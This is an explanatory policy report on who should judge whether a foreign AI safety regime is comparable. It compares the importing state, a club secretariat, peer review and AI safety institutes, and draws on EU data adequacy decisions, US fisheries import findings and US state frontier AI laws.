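# Who should judge whether a foreign AI safety regime is comparable: importing states, a club secretariat, peer review or AI safety institutes

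## What is being decided, and who could decide it?

An AI safety regime is the set of laws, agencies and working practices through which a country tries to keep AI models from causing serious harm. These regimes differ between countries, but a developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it almost everywhere. A country that regulates frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) must therefore decide how to treat models from countries with different rules. It could admit them on easy terms after a comparability finding, which is a formal ruling that the other country's rules achieve enough of what its own rules achieve to justify market access. The adjudicator is whoever makes that ruling. The importing state is the country whose market the model would enter, and the reviewed state is the country whose regime is being examined.

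Very little has been written about who should judge whether a foreign AI safety regime is comparable. Governments have made similar rulings for years in data protection, fisheries, aviation, ozone protection and money laundering control, and most of the evidence comes from those fields.

### Why a club would need comparability findings

A state with strict AI rules can still be harmed by AI from countries with lax ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argued that people anywhere can use many models over the internet, thieves can copy a model's digital files, and an attacker can release a pathogen far from where an AI system helped to design it. The strict state can also suffer commercially. If governments believe that loose rules give their companies an edge, each has a motive to loosen its own, and the state that stays strict loses business.

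Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how companies escape strict rules by moving the regulated activity to a laxer country while still serving customers in the strict one. Google arguably did this with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where the fair-use doctrine protected it from copyright claims, and Europeans could still use the service. An AI developer could do the same by training its model in a laxer country. The company may also share its gains with the host country through well-paid jobs and exports, which gives the host its own reasons to stay lax.

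A strict state can respond by applying its law to foreign companies. The EU's AI Act can already bind a provider anywhere in the world whose system affects the EU market. But if many states do the same, developers face overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties, and each regulator has to supervise companies abroad. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) drew a more modest recommendation from a meeting of experts: Britain should rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. They added that no state can build such a system of mutual assurance alone.

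One option is a club of states that share minimum AI safety rules and treat outsiders less favourably until the club finds their rules comparable. In the most detailed version, Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave the supervision of individual companies to national regulators. Participating states would make market access conditional by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also withhold inputs such as specialised chips. Optionally, enforcing the import ban would itself be a condition of certification. Members of most international schemes are tempted to leave enforcement to others, but here a member that stopped enforcing would risk losing its own certificate, so members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

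It is doubtful that enough states would join a club. Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to fragment rather than harmonise globally, with some restricted blocs of like-minded countries, which is roughly what a club would be. They also warn that companies may play governments off against each other. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report the analyst Anton Leicht's harsher view that no international instrument can bind a US government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. If Leicht is right, a club could still form, but the United States, the most important outsider, might never ask for a finding of comparability.

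If a club does form, somebody will have to judge whether outsiders' different rules have the same effect as its own, unless members choose one of two extremes. They could require outsiders to copy their rules word for word, which would make comparison unnecessary but exclude almost everyone. Or they could accept any law described as an AI safety law, whatever it required, which would leave the club protecting no one.

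### Four tasks and three layers of evidence

That judgment is one of four tasks that discussions of "an international body for AI" often treat as one: setting the standard, gathering facts about the reviewed state, giving the verdict and imposing the consequence. Different bodies can do these tasks. In an example that Trager and colleagues use, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards for aviation safety, audits each state's system of oversight and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then gives its own verdict, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short. In the AI scheme that Trager and colleagues propose, the international body would also give the verdict, and states would only impose the consequence.

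Strictly speaking, the adjudicator is whoever gives the verdict. The tasks should be kept separate because a candidate may be good at one and unfit for another. For example, a laboratory that is very good at testing models has no special claim to decide whether a market should close. A committee of ministers can make that decision without understanding the tests.

An adjudicator has three kinds of evidence to examine: the rules on paper, the capacity to enforce them, and the results in practice. The rules are the easiest to obtain, but they can mislead. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI, including US state bills and the EU's code of practice. All nine give developers four duties: to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. An adjudicator who checked only for these duties would call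 the regimes equivalent, even though the EU's rules reach smaller models and cover harms that the American bills leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

A regime's capacity to enforce its rules depends on powers, staff and money. A government institute might find a dangerous capability in a model a week before release and have no legal means to delay it. Schwab and colleagues found that the governments in their sample had given almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack treat a failure to enforce as grounds for refusing certification, just as they do lax rules.

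Results are harder to interpret. If testers can easily strip the safeguards from a model released in full compliance with the reviewed state's law, that counts against the regime, even if the statute looks good. But good results may owe little to the regime. Schwab and colleagues describe two rival accounts of how developers comply. In one, a developer sells the same model everywhere and changes only the documentation. In the other, the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code apply them in every market. If the second account is correct, a country with no rules of its own could show excellent results because its developers follow Europe's. An adjudicator would then need all three layers, since none is sufficient alone.

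### The four candidates

The importing state could decide by itself. Its regulator or ministry would study the foreign regime, apply its own law and announce the outcome, as the FAA does for foreign airline oversight. The state needs nobody's consent, and it answers to the people whom a dangerous model would harm. But its domestic companies might welcome the exclusion of a foreign rival.

A club could give the decision to a secretariat, a permanent staff employed by an international body rather than by its member governments. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would need such a staff. They would put it under a board drawn from states that build frontier AI, states that do not, technical experts and civil society, partly to stop governments from using the organisation for political ends outside its mandate.

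Under peer review, officials from other states examine one state's rules and practice and write a report, which the whole group then adopts. The best-known model is used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. At a more technical level, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, manages peer reviews among the bodies that assess products against its standards. Trager and colleagues note that it forbids countries to duplicate the tests, so that no country can make the process more burdensome or more political.

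AI safety institutes, the newest candidate, are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Some now use other names, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Several cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The institutes have hands-on knowledge of models that the other candidates would have to get from elsewhere. But they usually examine models, while a comparability finding requires a ruling about a country.

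### Five tests and two errors

Expertise here means the ability to assess all three layers, which takes engineers, lawyers and people who know how regulators work day to day. Legitimacy is the acceptance of an adjudicator's right to decide, especially by those who dislike the decision. Resistance to capture is the ability to withstand pressure from a company, an industry or a government that wants decisions to favor its own interests. Appeal rights allow a refused state or company to have someone else review the decision. Speed covers the time to reach a first verdict and, equally, the time to revise it after the facts change.

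No candidate is likely to do well on every test, because some of the tests conflict. Allowing appeals, for example, slows decisions. Expertise can also lead to capture. Trager and colleagues observed in 2023 that a small number of private organisations held most of the knowledge needed to write AI standards, so an adjudicator would have to learn from the companies with the most at stake in its decisions.

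An adjudicator can mistakenly accept a weak regime as comparable (a false acceptance) or reject an adequate one (a false refusal). After a false acceptance, people in the importing state bear most of the risk, though people elsewhere share it if the harm spreads. Developers under strict rules lose business to competitors who spent less on safety, and other governments learn that a weak regime is good enough to be accepted. After a false refusal, the reviewed state and its companies lose sales, customers in the importing state lose a useful product, and the reviewed state's government gets nothing in return for the political risk it took by regulating.

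A company wrongly shut out of a market knows at once what it has lost and can hire lawyers, while the future victims of a false acceptance do not know who they are. This difference probably pushes adjudicators toward acceptance, but domestic industry can push the other way. Lancieri and colleagues point out that captured regulators sometimes shape local law to hinder imports and favour local companies. A regulator in that position would have reason to welcome a false refusal.

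### Where things stand in December 2026

There is no AI club with conditional market access, and no binding procedure by which a country or group of countries rules on whether another's AI safety regime is comparable.

Governments have discussed related questions several times in recent months. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website, asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. In the same month, Canada's AI minister spoke of talks with foreign counterparts about an AI safety organisation, The Canadian Press reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The chair's statement from the October meeting of G7 digital ministers mentions a high-level expert group as an option, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明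 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. Nine governments and nine companies promised a common evaluation framework in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, but attached no market-access terms to it. The United States joined eight partners in a November pact, according to *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, citing a Financial Times report), but that pact concerns AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, not the quality of safety rules.

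The closest thing to a club appeared on the exporter's side. In June 2026 Washington cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026), in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, reported from the Evian summit that delegates were discussing an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. Such a scheme would also need somebody to decide which foreigners qualify, but the state that supplies the models would control access.

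A club that opened now would have little to compare. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. If the club's minimum rules included such a requirement, an honest adjudicator would have to refuse all nineteen jurisdictions other than the EU.

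### How far other fields can serve as a guide

There are no AI cases to study, so the evidence has to come from older regimes, and AI differs from them in ways that affect the adjudicator. Customs officers can stop a container of fish, but AI services cross borders without passing through customs. Lancieri and colleagues argue that this makes evasion much easier for digital products, because blocking a website is difficult and has side effects. Finance seems closer to AI because money also moves electronically, but it mostly moves through banks that need a licence from the importing state. AI models don't need such an intermediary, and once a developer has published a model's files, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. A refusal would therefore most affect companies with local offices and paying customers, which may not be the most dangerous suppliers.

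Few firms build frontier models, and most of the leading ones are in the United States or China. A ruling on a country's frontier AI regime may therefore amount to a ruling on two or three companies, whereas a ruling on its fisheries or privacy law affects a great many businesses. Each of those AI companies would have every reason to fight the ruling and the money to do so. The adjudicator would also have few cases to learn from. Market access gives an importing state leverage over an exporter of fish, but less over a supplier whose product has no close substitute. European governments were dealing with such suppliers in June, when they asked for American models.

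The technology being regulated also changes within months. Trager and colleagues noted that new models can surprise their own developers, and that systems built on an existing model can transform its capabilities after release. Regimes change quickly too, and a study of the US regime begun in March 2026 would have needed much rewriting by July. According to CSIS, Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April led the White House to consider government review of the most capable models before release. By the end of June, the administration had set up a voluntary version of that review and blocked foreign access to two models.

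## How does an importing state judge a foreign regime by itself?

The European Union already decides by itself whether other countries protect personal data well enough for European companies to send data there. The United States likewise decides whether other countries protect marine mammals well enough for Americans to import their fish. California, New York and Illinois have recently written a similar test into their laws on frontier AI models.

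### The EU's adequacy decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. Companies prefer to rely on an adequacy decision, the privacy version of a comparability finding, which the European Commission issues under Article 45. Once the Commission has approved a country, companies can send data there without asking for permission.

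Article 45 requires the Commission to examine the country's law broadly, including its privacy legislation, its respect for human rights, the access that police and intelligence services have to personal data, and the remedies open to people whose data is misused. The Commission must also check that the country has an effective, independent regulator with adequate enforcement powers, and must consider the treaties the country has joined. These criteria cover the rules and the capacity to enforce them, but they do not directly measure results, such as how often companies in the country misuse data. An AI version could borrow most of these criteria but would have to add evidence about the models themselves.

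The regulation does not define "adequate". The EU's Court of Justice supplied the test in a case about data transfers to the United States (Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan, *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?*, 2025). Foreign protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, both in law and in practice, but it need not be identical.

Much of the work happens before the formal procedure begins. Lynskey and colleagues studied every adequacy decision under the GDPR and the 1995 directive before it. They describe a political stage in which the Commission holds detailed talks with the other country, and that country informally commits to bringing its standards into line with the EU's. The talks with the United States led to an "agreement in principle", which President Biden and the Commission's president announced in March 2022. The draft decision came nine months later.

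The Commission then asks for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national privacy regulators and the EU's own data protection supervisor. In November 2025, for example, the Board gave its opinion on a draft decision for Brazil. According to National Law Review's *EPDB Adopts Opinion on Brazil Adequacy Decision* (2025), it examined Brazil's privacy rules and Brazilian police and security agencies' access to data from Europe.

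The Board's opinion does not bind the Commission, which approved Japan even though the Board reported that it still had "a number of concerns". The Board's predecessor, a working party of much the same regulators, seems to have had more influence because it joined the process earlier and dealt with foreign governments directly. For instance, it put its own questions to New Zealand's privacy commissioner and wrote to Israel about the issues that needed reform. The Board now depends on information the Commission gathers, and it receives the file after the Commission has drafted a favourable decision. Lynskey and colleagues conclude that the Commission has marginalised expert advice.

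After the Board gives its opinion, a committee of member state representatives votes on the draft, and a rejection stops the decision. The committee met 25 times between the GDPR's entry into force and April 2025, but it has never rejected a draft. The Commission then adopts the decision, which may cover a whole country, one territory or one sector of the economy.

After adopting a decision, the Commission must monitor the country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If the country no longer offers adequate protection, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, again with a committee vote. In an emergency it can act immediately. It must also consult the country about how to fix the problem.

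In practice, reviews have confirmed what the Commission had already decided. In January 2024, more than five and a half years after the GDPR took effect, it finished reviewing eleven decisions that predated the regulation and kept them all. Lynskey and colleagues point to gaps that the old working party had already identified. In 2001, for example, it said that data should not leave Canada for a further country without a contract or a comparable safeguard. Canada still required only transparency in 2024, but the Commission renewed its approval under a test that had become stricter. The Board gave no formal opinion on any of the eleven reviews because, as it explained in a letter to the Commission (EDPB, 2024), the Commission had not repealed, amended or suspended any decision. On that reading of the rules, the independent experts have a formal say when the Commission proposes to withdraw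 an approval but not when it proposes to keep one, even though a mistaken renewal is the error that harms people in the importing state.

An expiry date makes it harder for the Commission to leave an old approval in place. Its 2021 decision on the United Kingdom had an expiry date, so the Commission had to decide again after Britain changed its law. A British act of 2025 allows companies to process data for certain purposes, such as catching offenders, without weighing those purposes against the individual's rights. The Commission still proposed to extend its approval. According to the EDPB's *Draft UK adequacy decisions*, the Board asked the Commission to closely monitor how Britain enforces its rules.

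Companies in a country without an adequacy decision can still receive European data through other legal routes. The most common is a contract with standard clauses that bind the recipient to European requirements. The exporter must then check for itself whether the destination country's law would undermine the contract. A similar arrangement for AI would let a developer from a country without a comparability finding enter the market by complying directly with the importing state's rules. Wrongly refusing a finding would then do less harm, so the adjudicator could perhaps be stricter.

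### American verdicts on foreign fisheries

The US Marine Mammal Protection Act is harsher, because a refusal stops imports. It bans fish from foreign fisheries that kill or seriously injure marine mammals in excess of US standards. The US government must insist on "reasonable proof" from the exporting country, which therefore carries the burden of proof. The fisheries service of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA Fisheries) makes the comparability findings. NOAA Fisheries' *Implementation of Fish and Fish Product Import Provisions* (2025) describes the method and announces the first findings for every country that exports fish to the United States.

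The foreign rules must be "comparable in effectiveness" to the American ones, meaning they must achieve comparable results but need not be identical. The Act does not define "U.S. standards", so the agency compares foreign rules with those for the domestic fishing fleet.

The agency first sorts fisheries by risk. It classes a fishery as low-risk if it has no more than a remote chance of catching marine mammals, and all others as higher-risk, including those the agency has too little information about. This gives exporting countries a reason to collect data. An adjudicator of AI safety regimes could apply the same rule to a country that cannot say what its developers' models can do.

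Each country then applies on behalf of its fisheries. It must describe where and how its fleets fish, list the marine mammals in those waters with estimates of their numbers, and report how many die each year in the nets. It must also describe its monitoring programmes and its measures to reduce accidental catches, and supply copies of the relevant laws. The agency adds other readily available information and works with the State Department, the US Trade Representative and outside experts.

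Every country must first show that it prohibits the intentional killing of marine mammals during fishing, or can reliably certify that its exports do not come from such killing. The agency refuses any country that shows neither, however good its other rules are. For higher-risk fisheries, the agency then compares the whole regulatory programme with the American one. It concentrates on dangerous equipment such as gillnets, on missing safeguards, and on animal populations that are small or shrinking fast. It also considers each country's resources, so a poor country does not face quite the same expectations as a rich one.

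A small group of officials inside the agency makes the decision. *Issuance of Marine Mammal Protection Act (MMPA) Comparability Findings* (Cole, 2025) is a decision memorandum from the agency's international affairs office to the Assistant Administrator for Fisheries, who made the determinations for the 2025 round. Other governments supplied evidence but had no vote.

In September 2025 the agency announced its findings on about 2,500 fisheries in 135 nations. It accepted every fishery in 89 nations and some of the fisheries in another 34, including China, Indonesia and Mexico. It refused every fishery in eight nations that had applied, including Russia and Namibia, and in four that had not. NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Protection Act Comparability Finding Determinations for Harvesting Nations* confirms a total of 240 refused fisheries in 46 nations. The agency accepted about nine fisheries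 in ten, and most of the 46 nations kept part of their access. The import ban began on January 1, 2026, and the findings last until the end of 2029 unless the agency revokes them.

Refused countries could reapply from the day the ban began, and some quickly succeeded. In March 2026 the agency cleared New Caledonia, Grenada and Ireland, and in June it cleared Suriname, which brought the number of fully accepted nations to 93. After a US court suspended the ban on swimming crab from four Asian countries, the agency reconsidered their fisheries. In May it accepted those of Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam but refused those of the Philippines, whose swimming crab has been banned since June 11.

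Those reversals could mean that the threat of a ban made countries protect marine mammals better, or that governments learned to write better applications. Vietnam, for example, had split its single crab fishery into four by type of equipment. It is impossible to tell from the new verdicts alone whether fewer animals are dying. Mexico's case is clearer, and discouraging. In 2019 the agency revoked its findings for several gillnet fisheries in the Upper Gulf of California, home of the vaquita, a porpoise close to extinction, because Mexico had failed to show that it was enforcing adequate protection. Six years later Mexico still had not shown it, and the ban remained.

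Judging fisheries one by one lets the agency refuse a dangerous fishery without punishing every exporter in the country, and a similar approach would suit AI well. An adjudicator could accept a country's rules for models that a developer runs on its own servers, and refuse its rules for models whose files anyone can download. Evidence of results would be less useful for AI. Observers on boats can count dead dolphins every year, but the worst AI accidents may be so rare that a record without any proves little. Enforcement would differ too, because the fish bans rely on customs officers, who use product codes to stop banned fish and require certificates for similar products that remain legal.

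### State AI laws that recognise federal rules

The closest thing to a comparability test in AI law is within one country, the United States, where three states have passed frontier AI laws that let a state agency recognise federal rules as a substitute for the state's own. The California Legislature passed its law in 2025, and the New York State Senate's text of the amended New York act has a clause very similar to California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in 2026, has a broader clause.

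All three statutes contain the same test for incident reporting. The federal requirements must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," those of the state. The federal rule must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, which in Illinois it must do "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act". The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
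|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties that federal compliance can satisfy** | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, safety frameworks and independent audits |
| **Agency's power** | May recognise a qualifying federal rule | May recognise a qualifying federal rule | Must recognise qualifying federal rules |
| **State's usual reporting deadline** | 15 days after discovering an incident | 72 hours after confirming an incident or having good reason to believe in one | 72 hours after having good reason to believe in an incident |
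| **Copy of the federal report to the state** | Not required | Required | Not required |

The agency first has to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. A developer can then declare to the agency that it intends to follow the designated rule. The state treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal requirements, and failing to meet them violates state law. The developer can withdraw its declaration and return to the state's requirements. If the federal rule weakens, the agencies in California and New York must revoke their recognition, while the one in Illinois must update its guidance.

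This arrangement avoids a problem that neither the Commission nor NOAA has solved, which is how to judge whether a foreign government will enforce its rules. The American states recognise the federal rule but keep the power to punish violations of it. Even voluntary federal guidance can qualify, because a developer that chooses to be held to it breaks state law if it then fails to comply. A country importing AI could do the same with foreign rules, at least for developers with offices or assets within its reach. It would still need to find out about violations, which is probably why New York requires a copy of every federal incident report.

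The three laws also show how separate adjudicators can disagree about a single rule. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within ten days. California could accept the rule because it is stricter than its own 15-day limit. New York could hardly call ten days equivalent to its 72 hours, especially since its legislators had insisted on a tougher deadline than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, and that legislative leaders got the 72-hour limit restored.

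Illinois has the strictest test, because federal requirements must meet all of its conditions. A federal rule that covered only incident reporting would apparently not qualify, since the federal requirements must also include independent audits. CSIS notes that lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluation from both the California and New York bills before they became law. Illinois would therefore have to reject a federal law that copied California's, even though the Illinois and California laws have the same purpose and share much of their wording.

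No agency has had much to judge so far. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reported in September that Congress had yet to enact a comprehensive AI framework. The law firm also suggested that the clauses help protect state laws from being overridden by federal law, since courts have less reason to find a conflict when a state already accepts equivalent federal rules. A foreign government can't override an importing country's laws, so that country would need another reason to adopt a similar clause, such as reciprocal access for its own developers.

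None of the three clauses covers foreign law, so a developer that followed the EU's rules in full would get no credit under them. The introduced version of another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have given such credit. It would have protected developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a substantially similar protocol could have qualified instead by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code of practice. The legislature would have made the comparison once, in the statute. That avoids the need for a separate adjudicator, but if the EU later weakened its code, Illinois would have to pass a new law to withdraw its recognition.

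### The case for deciding alone, and the case against

The main advantage of this model is that the body judging the foreign regime belongs to the government that can enforce the verdict. NOAA closed the American market to 240 fisheries without needing a vote among fishing nations. The prospect of access can also lead foreign governments to change their laws without any refusal. The EDPB (2024) observed that the countries covered by the eleven old adequacy decisions had strengthened their privacy rules and moved closer to the EU's. Access to European data was probably not the only reason, since many countries have been updating their privacy laws, but these governments could have lost that access.

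The advantage shrinks when the exporter is powerful. The Commission has approved three successive arrangements for data transfers to the United States, the second and third after the Court of Justice annulled the previous one. In fisheries, the Southern Shrimp Alliance, an American industry group, cited a NOAA figure that the eight nations whose applications failed completely supplied only about 0.05 percent of imports by value. The group's members compete with foreign shrimp, and the figure leaves out large exporters such as China and Vietnam that lost part of their access. Still, both cases suggest that an importing state finds it easiest to refuse countries it can do without. In frontier AI, the country that most needs scrutiny may be the one whose models the importing state's companies already use.

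A second weakness is that the evidence comes largely from the government under review, which knows its own regime best but also wants to pass. The Southern Shrimp Alliance complained that NOAA had accepted Peru's commercial shrimp fishery while noting that no independent observers sailed with the fleet. Conservationists made a similar complaint about New Zealand, where fishing nets threaten the Māui dolphin. In Earthjustice's *Court rules U.S. unlawfully authorized seafood imports that threaten Māui dolphin*, a lawyer for the group accused the US government of "rubber-stamping" a foreign government's assertions. E&E News' *Court says New Zealand seafood imports defy marine mammal law* reported that a judge ordered the US government to reconsider. In March 2026, NOAA again found New Zealand's rules comparable.

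The problem would be worse in AI. Scientists can survey dolphins without a fishing ministry's permission, but outsiders usually cannot inspect an unreleased model or a developer's internal safety tests unless the developer or its government lets them. The importing state could require this access before finding a regime comparable, but a small state might not get it, and would also need staff who could interpret what they saw.

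An adjudicator that works under its own country's law will also tend to treat that law as the definition of safety. All the tests above allow for differences in wording, but each measures the foreign regime against the domestic one. The Commission's talks lead other countries to align their laws with the EU's, and Illinois would require audits even from a federal regime that controlled risk in some other way. The same tendency led to a dispute at the World Trade Organization over American rules for imported shrimp. It is especially harmful in AI safety, where nobody yet knows which rules work best, because an adjudicator that looked for audits would reject a regime that used a better method.

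Separate verdicts also create more work for the states under review. The 135 nations in the fisheries round had to satisfy only one importing state. If twenty members of an AI club each ran their own procedure, a state would have to answer twenty sets of questions about the same regime and might get twenty different verdicts. Larger countries might cope, but a small AI regulator could spend much of its staff time on applications.

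Defenders of the model reply that a government answerable for its citizens' safety cannot hand this decision to anyone else. If a dangerous model causes a disaster, voters will blame their own government, which cannot excuse itself by pointing to an international committee they never elected. American governors have used a version of this argument against their own federal government. Hochul wrote that Washington "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI", Route Fifty reported. According to Capitol News Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker said on signing his state's law that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act because many of them were captive to special interests. Both governors were defending the power to write AI rules, but the argument also applies to recognition, because a state that had to accept someone else's verdict on foreign rules could lose much of the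 protection its own rules provide.

The reply is a strong argument for keeping the power to refuse, but a weaker one for doing the whole assessment alone, since a government can use other people's tests and inspections and still take responsibility for the result. It also doesn't show that states can never share the verdict. The EU's 27 member governments all answer to their own voters, yet they let the Commission decide which countries protect their citizens' data. The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are not EU members. The member states accepted this arrangement with a committee that can block a decision and a court that can annul it. They also share a detailed privacy law that gives the Commission a common standard to apply, whereas the members of an AI club would first have to write one.

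## How would a club secretariat decide?

Once a club had written a common standard, it could employ a single staff to apply it. A foreign government would then answer one set of questions instead of twenty, and no single country's industry could rely on a sympathetic judge. The fullest plan for such a body is the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which no government has adopted. The best evidence on how such a body might work comes from audits by the UN's aviation agency and from a clause in the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

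### What the International AI Organization would examine

The organisation would examine national regulators, who would supervise developers. It would check whether a country had written the international standards into its law and could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect that it would also check whether the country's system achieved a defined list of outcomes, as evaluators of money-laundering controls already do.

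They leave the standards open but sketch one version based on licences. A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations. It would tell its regulator in advance how it planned to train the model, on what data and on which hardware, and the developer or outside testers would evaluate the risks. The regulator would need the technical means to confirm that the training had run on that hardware. The developer would also need a general licence to train large models, which would depend on its security and compliance record. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too. Their operators would have to account for every such chip they bought, report customers who trained frontier models, and turn away unlicensed developers.

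The data-centre rules would help with adjudication as well as regulation. The organisation could keep a register of who owns AI chips and where they are, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to track nuclear material. If a country reported no frontier training but hosted tens of thousands of the newest chips, the staff would know to ask why.

A secretariat that applied this sketch literally would refuse almost everyone, since neither the EU nor California requires a licence to train a frontier model. Trager and colleagues would, sensibly, allow governments some flexibility about the legal mechanism. But the secretariat would then face the same kind of question as the European Commission does when it decides whether foreign privacy law is "essentially equivalent" to EU law. Its staff would have to decide whether, say, mandatory audits and heavy liability are equivalent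 to a licence.

### How a certificate would gain its force

The organisation could not fine or ban anyone, so participating states would have to enforce its certificates through import bans and export controls. A certificate would be necessary but not sufficient for exports of chips, models and other AI products, because governments would keep their other export controls. Members of the groups that control exports of missile and chemical-weapons technology share information about their decisions, so that a buyer refused by one member cannot simply turn to another. An AI club would need a similar arrangement.

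The import rule would be harder to enforce. It would cover goods made with AI as well as AI itself, so the importing state would need to know which models a foreign manufacturer had used. Trager and colleagues point to forestry, where certifiers follow wood through the supply chain, and to new standards for recording the origin of digital files. But code written with an uncertified model may carry no trace of it. Chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, so the threat to withhold them is probably more credible, if the club includes the countries that make them.

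The optional requirement that states enact these trade rules themselves to be certified would discourage members from leaving enforcement to others. It would also make the agreement harder to start, because founding members would have to commit to more, and more fragile later. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow until the requirement lapsed or the whole agreement failed. That risk would also affect the secretariat's decisions. If it found its largest member ignoring the import ban, it could withdraw the member's certificate and risk a collapse, or it could overlook the violation.

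The proposal supports its claim that trade measures work with a 2022 review of research on treaties, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, by Steven Hoffman and co-authors. The clear successes in that review were treaties about trade and finance, which are not quite the same as safety treaties that use trade as a threat. But the review also identified enforcement mechanisms as the one design choice that might make other kinds of treaty more effective.

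Import bans must also comply with trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that they could, because the World Trade Organization's agreements allow measures necessary to protect life and health, unless these discriminate arbitrarily or are disguised protectionism. A government could presumably defend a ban more easily under this exception if an international body, rather than its own ministry, had judged the foreign regime not comparable.

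### Who would control the staff?

Governments would probably fight hardest over the board. The IAEA guarantees seats to the ten states that the outgoing board judges most advanced in atomic technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest similarly reserving seats for the leading AI states, with the list changing as other countries catch up. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private certifier of timber, divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, which makes capture by industry harder. Large states may not join without extra weight in decisions, which could also come from votes in proportion to GDP, permanent seats, or a rule of consensus, which in practice favours the powerful.

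These formulas matter more for a certifier than for a body that only writes standards, because the board's members would be under review. Consensus would let any member block a refusal of its own regime or an ally's. Reserved seats would guarantee a voice to the governments whose companies pose most of the risk, for as long as they stayed ahead. One remedy would be to let the board set the standards and choose the director, but not vote on individual countries.

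Trager and colleagues are unsure whether the organisation should belong to the UN, since the great powers agree much more about aviation safety than about AI. It could be a private non-profit body, or a partnership of governments, companies and charities like the vaccine alliance Gavi. The private route may be faster, but the organisation would have less legitimacy. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that administers internet domain names, does parts of its job well but still faces constant complaints, especially from governments that want more influence over it.

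Research suggests that the secretariat's staff should be independent of member governments, whatever its legal form. The proposal relies here on *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) by the political scientist Ranjit Lall, who also co-wrote the proposal. Lall assembled performance data on several dozen international organisations, partly from donor governments' official evaluations, and studied some of the organisations in detail, including the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and its World Food Programme. Organisations whose officials had more freedom from member states in making policy tended to perform better. In Lall's account, the main threat to performance is governments that use an organisation for narrow national ends, rather than officials who escape control.

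Success may also partly explain independence, since governments may leave a successful organisation alone. Delivering food is also very different from ruling on a great power's laws. Lall's other main finding is that formal rules do not guarantee independence, which is a bigger problem for anyone designing a new body. Officials gain independence in practice when they have allies outside national governments and when their work is too technical for governments to supervise closely. An AI secretariat's work would be technical, but the governments with most at stake employ their own AI experts. Trager and colleagues also suggest that the board could elect the staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. This could weaken the staff's independence, because officials who need the board's votes to keep their jobs have a reason not to rule against a board member's country.

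The organisation's staff would also offer to monitor companies directly for states that lacked the means to supervise developers, while the home state imposed any penalties. Such a state would save the cost of building a technical agency and might enter the international market sooner. International inspectors may also be more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared them to a lift company's inspectors, and remarked that people might trust a lift less if a sign said the building's owner had inspected it.

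The organisation would then certify a country largely on the basis of its own inspections. Trager and colleagues think certification might cost less in these cases, but part of any saving would come from having no independent check. To provide one, a separate team or outside auditors would have to review the countries that used the service.

### The problem of secrets

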